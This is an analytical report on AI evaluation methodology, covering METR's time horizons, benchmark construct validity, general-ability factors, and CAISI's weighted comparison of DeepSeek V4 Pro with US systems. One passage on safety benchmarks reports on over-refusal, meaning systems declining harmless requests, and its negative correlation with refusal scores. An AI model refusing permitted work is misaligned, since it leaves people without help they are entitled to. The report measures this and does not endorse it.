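In March 2026, a METR researcher reviewed the assumptions behind METR's time horizons and tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the longest and shortest estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. The researcher thinks the mix of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty. METR's intervals reflect this uncertainty, and often extend from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

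Removing a small share of the tasks can substantially change a system's time horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, and keeps the rest private. Using only the private tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most systems, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

That drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% on each. Although the tasks are public, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and the METR reviewer thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 does unusually well at this type of optimisation elsewhere too. Five tasks out of 228 therefore account for most of a difference of nearly five hours. If the scores are legitimate,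 both figures are correct measurements of the same system on slightly different mixes of tasks.

Short tasks can also change the horizon, and a system that gets better at them might appear to get worse at long ones. When the reviewer edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Under METR's curve, a capable system should almost never fail a very short task. Opus 4.6 sometimes did, and fitting the curve to those failures required a shallow slope. A shallow slope also predicts more success on long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. Without the failures, the slope could be steeper, and the 50% horizon fell.

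Time horizons differ most when the tasks come from another field. Using the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because AI systems are bad at perceiving what is on a screen. At that ratio, a system with a four-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes on visual computer use. The interval for Opus 4.6 does not come close to covering such a drop, because it is calculated by resampling software tasks, which don't depend on vision.

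### Whether human time captures difficulty

The time a task takes people doesn't fully determine how hard it is for an AI system. If it did, two-hour tasks would be equally hard in every field, whether they involved code or a screen. Further evidence comes from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price that someone paid for it. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, but OpenAI found that it didn't correlate with whether a system succeeded. METR's author says he still doesn't know why.

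Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He used item response theory, which estimates the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from which tasks each system passed or failed. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A system therefore has to improve much less to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

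A suite built around task length may also contain too many tidy tasks. If METR wants tasks that take people two hours, it will tend to end up with ones that have precise instructions and an automatic check, because these are cheaper to build and grade than vague ones. This lengthens the time horizon only if vague two-hour tasks are harder for AI systems than precise ones.

The effect could be large because the slopes are shallow. Imagine a system that solves 70% of tidy two-hour tasks and 30% of vague ones. In a job where half the tasks are vague, it succeeds 50% of the time at two hours, so its horizon for that job is two hours. In a suite where only a tenth are vague, it succeeds 66% of the time. If the slope is 0.6, METR's formula turns that into a horizon of

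$$h = 2 \times \left(\frac{0.66}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

A change of 16 percentage points in the success rate has tripled the horizon, although the system is the same.

Finding out which task features matter has proved difficult. In a June 2026 analysis, the AI system GPT-5.4 entered the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and graded the task on about 25 features. These included whether the system attempting it could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether it needed new ideas. The analysis compared these features with how much better or worse four leading systems had done than their fitted curves predicted.

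The analysis found almost no pattern. The three features named in advance as most promising had small effects, and one of those effects was the opposite of what was expected. In the wider set, only whether a system could solve the task by combining approaches it had already learned had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That result was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

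The result is some evidence against a simple explanation of why systems do better on some METR tasks than others, but only weak evidence that tidiness doesn't matter, because nearly all of the tasks are tidy. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and skill, since almost all of them are tall. GPT-5.4 may also have graded some features badly, and several had vague definitions.

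### The people who set the clock

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the measure depends on which people METR times. It recruited skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Many tasks have only a few successful human attempts. Others have none, so a researcher estimates how long they would take, sometimes after asking an expert. Cotra notes that the longest tasks more often rely on such estimates.

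METR's reviewer calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, while 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Random errors like these tend to exaggerate the longest times in the suite, so a task recorded as taking 20 hours may be a shorter task that someone overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the longest 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reviewer thought any reduction from zero to 60% was possible.

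Some of METR's decisions lower the time horizon instead. METR leaves out failed human attempts, often because the person failed for an irrelevant reason. But if someone gives up after six hours, that at least hints that the task takes longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failures and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The time horizon also depends on whom METR timed. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says a specialist can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. A task that METR lists as ten hours could then take the right specialist an hour. A company deciding whether to give the task to its specialist or to an AI system would learn little from METR's ten-hour figure.

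### What the trend can absorb

METR's author accepts most of these points. His main reply is that the long-run rate of growth was always a more important result than the exact horizon of any one system. The original paper estimated that the horizon doubles every six or seven months. The tasks span lengths that differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, so misjudging a task's length by a factor of two or three has little effect on that rate.

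The reply holds for any error that changes all the horizons by the same proportion. Suppose that horizons rise from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have, the true horizons rose from half an hour to four hours, which is still three doublings. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the reply. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons estimated from another benchmark, WeirdML, in early 2026 were almost four times as long as METR's, but they doubled at a similar rate, about every five months.

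So the small number of testers, the omission of failed attempts and the choice of curve are serious objections to quoting "12 hours" as a fact about Opus 4.6, but they cast much less doubt on the upward trend.

Errors that grow with the length of the task distort the measured rate of progress. Suppose that METR times short tasks correctly but records long ones at twice their true length. The true horizons in the example would then have risen from one hour to four, doubling every six months. METR's author mentions a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks lack human times, a consistent error in estimating those times could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, because the necessary data are not public.

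The reply also does little for anyone who needs to know the horizon's actual length. Knowing that horizons double every few months doesn't help a firm decide whether to let an AI system do a four-hour repair unsupervised. A steady trend on tidy tasks doesn't guarantee the same trend on messy ones, where AI systems might improve more slowly. METR's author says that the tasks differ from real work because they are self-contained, well defined and less messy. Finding out whether those differences matter requires testing AI systems on different tasks.

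### Longer tasks and real work

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations relevant to speeding up AI research. METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

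*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. AI systems did less well on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason to be careful about inferring from a one-week horizon that a system can work unsupervised for a week.

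Companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks at the company without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under METR's formula, a system with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete just over 80% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed about half that share. The comparison isn't exact, since the agents may not all have been as capable as Astra, and OpenAI's researchers sometimes give agents unclear or impossible instructions. Still, the gap is what one would expect if METR's tasks were tidier than ordinary research.

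Naam is more critical. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for such faulty instructions, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons he projects from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap may come from his projection, which uses a general index of AI capability instead of a METR measurement. Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If he is right, his objection also applies to the trend, which METR's author considers the sounder result.

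We can make a rough check by applying METR's formula to OpenAI's figures. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest rate. The check is rough because each curve has only two points, and we have to extend the March curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table. It also concerns the 50% horizon, so it doesn't contradict what Naam says about 80%.

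In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves its AI systems to users. If OpenAI's researchers asked their agents to monitor more training runs and write less of this code, the overall success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved at either.

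## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after

METR and OpenAI describe their results by the kind of work in the tasks, such as software engineering or monitoring training runs. Many other benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning or knowledge. Two benchmarks may both be labeled tests of reasoning, although one consists of school mathematics problems and the other of puzzles from a law school entrance exam. If both do measure reasoning, they should rank AI systems in much the same order, and their rankings should be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a benchmark of something else, such as factual knowledge.

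Psychologists call the first property convergent validity and the second discriminant validity. The table gives invented rankings of five systems on three benchmarks.

| System | First reasoning benchmark | Second reasoning benchmark | Knowledge benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 5th |
| D | 4th | 4th | 2nd |
| E | 5th | 5th | 4th |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. For n systems whose ranks differ by d, it is

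$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between two benchmarks equals 1 when they rank models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. The two reasoning benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but only 0.3 and 0.5 with the knowledge benchmark, so the labels appear to be right. If all three correlations were 0.9, the rankings would not be evidence that the first two benchmarks measure reasoning in particular.

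### 56 benchmarks and 53 systems

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 AI systems from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks.

The researchers first had to decide which benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing, which is difficult because builders describe their aims vaguely. For each benchmark, they took a phrase from the paper that introduced it, then grouped similar phrases under 11 labels. Where they could, they used the categories of HELM, an earlier large study of benchmarks. For example, they put a benchmark meant to test "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". Because the labels are broad, two benchmarks with the same label may give conflicting results either because one is faulty or because their builders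 meant different things.

Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best systems barely beat the average ones, and four on which three systems came out in a different order from HELM's. In bAbI, one of the second four, the instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". 47 of the systems scored zero on those 52.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the capability benchmarks ranked systems fairly similarly. Summarization differed from the other three capability labels. Within those three, two benchmarks with the same label were no more correlated, on average, than two with different labels. For example, a system's rank on one reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

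Overall rankings could hide differences between individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also examined 37 benchmarks whose answers are simply right or wrong. They used a basic form of item response theory, in which the chance that system m answers question i correctly depends only on the system's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per system and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and tested how well each version predicted them. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a version gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict better.

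| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities helped less than treating two reasoning benchmarks that way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning benchmarks measure a shared ability that the knowledge benchmarks don't.

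The test conditions may have contributed. Desai and colleagues generally limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (fragments of words). A system that doesn't reason in hidden text first has no room to work through a problem, so a reasoning question becomes more like a test of recall.

### Safety labels

Correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label were on average 0.29 lower than correlations between benchmarks with the same capability label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, they were often near zero or negative.

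Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several separate things, just as the Apgar score for newborns adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. Even so, if a system comes first on one bias benchmark, a buyer has little reason to expect it to come first on another.

Refusal benchmarks reward a system for declining harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless ones. Systems that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues treat the two concepts as clearly distinct, but both kinds of benchmark may largely measure how readily a system refuses and score it in opposite directions. The large gain in the table may not rule this out, because the single-ability version of the formula cannot represent an inverse relationship.

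Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to rankings on other kinds of safety benchmark, though only by 0.04 on average. The relationship between safety and capability can also be negative. WMDP measures dangerous knowledge with questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so a more knowledgeable system tends to look less safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues scored each refusal as a wrong answer, so its score combines refusals with gaps in knowledge.

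### Agreement that comes from the format

Scores on two benchmarks can also agree because the benchmarks use the same question format and grading method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods to find out whether results depend more on the trait or on the method.

Desai and colleagues compared scores from bias benchmarks that rate race and gender separately. If gender bias is a stable property of a system, its gender scores on two benchmarks should agree well. But the average correlation was 0.72 higher between race and gender scores on the same benchmark than between scores for the same bias on different benchmarks.

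They also compared all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The best predictor of whether two benchmarks' rankings agreed was whether both used an AI system to judge the answers, and sharing a label added no predictive value. But AI judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the comparison can hardly separate the effect of the judge from that of the subject. The exception, which uses multiple-choice questions, produced rankings more like those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than those of the other refusal benchmarks. This suggests that format affects rankings, but it is only one case.

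### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a system is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A system that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have misread the question.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers, and the average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They had reason to expect this, because an earlier analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had also linked BBQ to reasoning. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result that OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic reported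 when it launched Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer might raise BBQ accuracy by training a system to read more carefully, without changing how it treats people.

BBQ may still have something to do with bias, because the other bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that a weak correlation with them is not strong evidence against it. A more direct test would be to make a system read more carefully without altering its stereotypes, and measure how much its BBQ score changes.

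Desai and colleagues found a similar mismatch for DecodingTrust-Fair, which tests whether a model's predictions of who earns more than $50,000, based on various personal attributes, differ by race and gender. Its rankings correlated more closely with those of knowledge benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks. However, they chose to test this benchmark after seeing its correlations, so the statistical test partly repeats the observation that prompted it. By contrast, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fit its own label much better than any capability label they tried.

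Eight of their nine main results held among both older and newer systems when they split the sample at October 2024. A more serious limitation is that they did not adjust for general ability, which could raise a system's scores on many benchmarks at once. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agree only because of general ability, their scores might still reflect different things after adjusting for it.

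### Three accounts of a valid test

Whether a correlation is evidence against a benchmark's label also depends on what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of test validity from psychology.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a concept such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and to things people can observe. They called this web of relations a nomological network. On this view, the builder of a reasoning benchmark would have to write down the network before writing any questions. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle,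 and a general factor is at the top.

The builder would then make a separate benchmark for each narrow reasoning task and check that independently made benchmarks of the same task agree. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the results. If the network is right, that score should, across many systems, rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Logic puzzles alone would fail this standard because they leave out much of what the theory counts as reasoning.

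Samuel Messick and Michael Kane apply validity to the inferences people draw from a score. A firm that wanted to use a reasoning score to choose a system for filling in tax forms would have to argue that the grading is correct, that the score would hold for new questions, and that tax forms require the same skills as the questions. It would also have to address the consequences of mistakes. The same benchmark could support this use but not another, much as one score can have several keys in the DEKI account.

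Under Denny Borsboom's standard, which is the strictest, a reasoning benchmark is valid only if reasoning ability exists in the systems and differences in it cause differences in their scores. Agreement with other benchmarks would not be enough. Researchers could try to show validity by identifying the parts of a system that do the reasoning, altering them and checking whether the score changes as expected. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but Freiesleben judges the evidence for broad abilities too patchy.

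Freiesleben prefers the first account. He considers Borsboom's demand too strong for language models, since people can usefully describe a system as good at reasoning without settling what exists inside it. Messick and Kane avoid that problem, but their account does little to help a benchmark builder decide what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that theoretical concepts usually need a network. Freiesleben adds that networks are easier to test on AI systems than on people, because researchers can give the same system many more tests.

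Benchmark builders have good reason to first write down a network of how they expect abilities to relate, because it makes testable predictions that a benchmark's name alone does not. For example, a builder might predict that reasoning scores will have a low correlation with emotional intelligence, and the results could show otherwise. The case for basing the network on a theory of human abilities is weaker. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort leaderboard results into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not find an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may differ from the human one, but he starts from the human one partly because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense.

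When results contradict the network, the benchmarks may be faulty or the theory may be wrong about AI systems, and the correlations can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Desai and colleagues' results are a hard case for this policy because better benchmarks might separate reasoning from knowledge, but the two may also be much less separate in these systems than in people. A builder who always attributes such results to faulty benchmarks would never discover the second possibility. Revising the network instead changes what "reasoning" means, and a builder who does this should state the change.

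A well-supported network would also leave most of the payroll firm's problem unsolved. The firm wants to know whether a system will repair its software, and a correlation between reasoning and working memory doesn't answer that. Freiesleben's procedure does include a check that a score predicts the outcome people use it for. He also expects Messick and Kane's approach to become more useful once attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores. People already buy AI systems based on benchmark results, so there seems to be little reason to delay using that approach.

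### If one general factor explains most scores

Benchmarks' failure to separate reasoning from knowledge can also be a reason to worry less about which tasks evaluators choose. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, g, to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test results.

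The figure is higher for AI systems. Ilić and Gignac put it at 66% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75%, based on 156 systems and 10 benchmarks.

*AI Cartography* (2026) gives a formal version of the hypothesis that a single factor explains everything benchmarks have in common. The score x of system i on question j of benchmark k is

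$$x_{ikj} = \lambda_{kj}\, g_i + \epsilon_{ikj}$$

where g is the system's general ability, λ is how strongly the question depends on it, and ε is error specific to the question. If this is right, every benchmark measures the same ability, whatever its title.

The choice of tasks would then hardly affect rankings. If general ability accounts for 75% of the variation on every benchmark and the rest is unrelated, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.75. The average of ten such benchmarks has a much higher correlation with the average of ten others:

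$$\frac{10 \times 0.75}{1 + 9 \times 0.75} \approx 0.97$$

An evaluator could use either set of ten and get nearly the same ranking, which is part of the appeal of a combined index such as Epoch AI's.

But the calculation assumes that both sets of ten come from a pool of similar benchmarks. The 75% figure comes from benchmarks that researchers picked because they are widely accepted as measures of AI "intelligence". Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of their benchmarks may have inflated their own figure. If Desai and colleagues' bias and refusal benchmarks were added to the pool, one factor would probably explain less. The general factor's apparent strength therefore depends partly on which benchmarks researchers choose.

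### Whether the general factor is just size

Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are usually older. Kearns suspects that the general factor in AI systems has a similar explanation. Larger systems tend to do better on most tasks, so researchers who don't account for size may mistake its effect for an ability.

Kearns used results from 4,395 publicly available systems on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that could be predicted from the system's number of parameters. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains. A better measure of scale might explain more, because parameter count ignores how much data a developer used in training.

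An ordinary factor analysis of the scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the sets of questions shared. Kearns then fitted what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. In this model, a system with n parameters has abilities

$$f = w \log n + \epsilon$$

where w is how strongly each ability depends on size and ε is whatever size doesn't explain. These abilities then determine the scores, with some error, along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor gave way to three smaller ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

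Another of Kearns's results casts doubt on that conclusion. The structured model adds size to the ordinary one and replaces its straight line with an S-shaped curve. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor still broke up, so the curve seems to be responsible. The three factors also don't rule out a general one, since Kearns allowed them to correlate. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory likewise places a general factor above several broad abilities.

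The structured model predicted scores on new sets of questions somewhat better than a method that does not account for measurement error, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 sets.

Even if size explained the whole general factor, evaluators could still rank systems well with almost any benchmark, as long as larger systems were better at everything. Whether size explains the factor matters more to someone choosing between two systems of the same size. If scores follow a bell curve, two sets of questions with a correlation of 0.64 put a random pair of systems in opposite orders about 27% of the time. At a correlation of 0.48, this rises to about 33%.

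### What a correlation leaves open about one system

A single general factor could explain all the differences between systems on two benchmarks without showing how hard the second benchmark is. At the payroll firm, the three systems ranked in the same order as on the benchmark but succeeded at far fewer repairs than their scores suggested.

Adjusting for the difference in difficulty still leaves a good deal of uncertainty about any one system. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.75, and scores on the second have a standard deviation of 15 points across systems, a prediction from the first has a 95% margin of error of

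$$1.96 \times 15 \times \sqrt{1-0.75^2} \approx 19 \text{ points}$$

A system with a predicted score of 60% might therefore score 41% or 79%. Even this margin holds only if the system resembles those used to calculate the correlation. A developer that trained a system heavily on mathematics could raise its mathematics score without improving its reading comprehension. An evaluator relying on the old correlation would then overestimate how well it reads.

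## Choosing, weighting and publishing a set of benchmarks

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre and part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest system from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best US systems. Based on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, CAISI judged the gap to be only about two months. If a single general ability explained nearly all benchmark scores, the two sets of benchmarks should have given similar estimates.

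CAISI's 1 May report lists scores on nine benchmarks in five domains. Its table compares V4 with Claude Opus 4.6, a US system that was then about two months old.

| Domain | Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46% | 32% (estimated) | −14 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 60% | 44% | −16 |
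| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 94% | 96% | +2 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, a system must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is an older set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize. The mathematics problems are at the level of advanced high school contests.

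### Averages and weights

The simplest way to combine the nine scores is a plain average, which gives 76.9% for Opus 4.6 and 72.1% for V4. Three of the nine benchmarks are mathematics contests, so mathematics makes up a third of this average, whether or not anyone thinks it should.

CAISI gives each domain the same weight, then divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. With D domains and n benchmarks in a particular domain, each benchmark in that domain has the weight

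$$w = \frac{1}{D \times n}$$

Each mathematics contest therefore has a weight of 1/15 in the table, while ARC-AGI-2 has a weight of 1/5 because it is the only benchmark in its domain. Applying these weights to the same nine scores increases V4's deficit from 4.8 to 7.7 points.

| Scores included | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, plain average | 76.9% | 72.1% | −4.8 |
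| All nine, equal weight for each domain | 70.7% | 63.1% | −7.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 only | 56.3% | 40.7% | −15.7 |
| The other six only | 87.2% | 87.8% | +0.7 |
| Software engineering only | 69.5% | 59.0% | −10.5 |
| Mathematics only | 93.7% | 96.3% | +2.7 |

V4's entire deficit comes from three benchmarks. On the other six it leads by 0.7 points, which is effectively a tie. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese system, gives V4's score on each of those six with a margin of 1.2 to 3.1 points.

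Equal domain weights aren't necessarily right either. They make one set of puzzles count as much as three mathematics contests combined, and the result depends on where CAISI drew the boundaries between domains. If CAISI had counted ARC-AGI-2 as mathematics, leaving four domains, the deficit would be 6.6 points. The payroll firm would do better to look only at software engineering, where V4 is well behind, while a mathematics tutoring company might reasonably prefer V4.

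### Combining scores with item response theory

Averages also can't be compared fairly when systems have taken different benchmarks. For example, technical problems left GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI system that CAISI also tested, without a score on ARC-AGI-2. If system A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, its average is 60%. If system B takes only the easy one and scores 75%, B has the higher average, although A did better on the only benchmark they both took.

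Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating how hard the tasks are. CAISI uses the one-parameter version, the same formula that Desai and colleagues fitted to pairs of benchmarks. In CAISI's notation, a system's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the system's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula. An evaluator can fit this formula even if some systems skipped some tasks.

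We can simplify the calculation by treating all tasks within a benchmark as equally hard. A's odds of success on the easy tasks are 4 to 1 and B's are 3 to 1, so B's odds are three quarters of A's. The formula applies that ratio to every task. A's odds on the hard tasks are 2 to 3, so B's predicted odds are 1 to 2, or a score of 33%. B's average over both benchmarks would then be about 54%, which puts A ahead again.

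The one-parameter formula still needs weights. When every system has attempted every task, the formula ranks systems by their weighted totals, because a system's fitted ability depends only on that total. CAISI still had to choose the benchmarks and decide that each domain should count equally. Its overall comparison covers 35 systems and 16 benchmarks, including older ones that aren't in the table.

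More elaborate versions of IRT also estimate how sharply each task separates strong systems from weak ones, and give more weight to the tasks that do so best. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two systems with the same accuracy can then receive different ability scores because they failed different questions. The paper treats average accuracy and IRT ability as two different definitions of capability. An evaluator who switches from one to the other therefore changes what the number means, even if both are labelled "capability".

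Psychologists developed IRT for exams that many people take. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, and the systems' abilities may fall into clusters instead of following a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four tools for fitting IRT to see whether these differences matter. They simulated answers under 18,000 sets of conditions, using question difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few systems or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

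CAISI's 35 systems are few by the standards of human testing, so the warning is relevant to its comparison. It may apply less to the one-parameter version, which estimates only one number for each task. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well.

CAISI converts the abilities into points on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 has 999 points, V4 has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini has 749, with margins of 27 to 46 points. If V4 would solve a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times in four.

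CAISI had V4's results for only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, so it also used IRT to estimate the model's overall score on that benchmark. The estimate assumes that V4's ability and the difficulty of the challenges combine as in the IRT formula, so it is weaker evidence than a full run would be. The score has a weight of one fifth in the domain-weighted average, so if V4's real score were 42% instead of 32%, its deficit on that average would shrink from 7.7 points to 5.7. CAISI's July report still gave the estimate of 32%, without a margin of error.

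### Two months behind, or eight

CAISI arrived at the eight-month figure because V4 performed about as well on CAISI's suite as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also derived the two-month figure, using the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, on which V4 looked roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old.

DeepSeek's own claim was more modest. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), as quoted by Simon Willison, says that V4 falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and trails the leading systems by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes this as broadly consistent with estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates therefore differ by two to five months rather than six.

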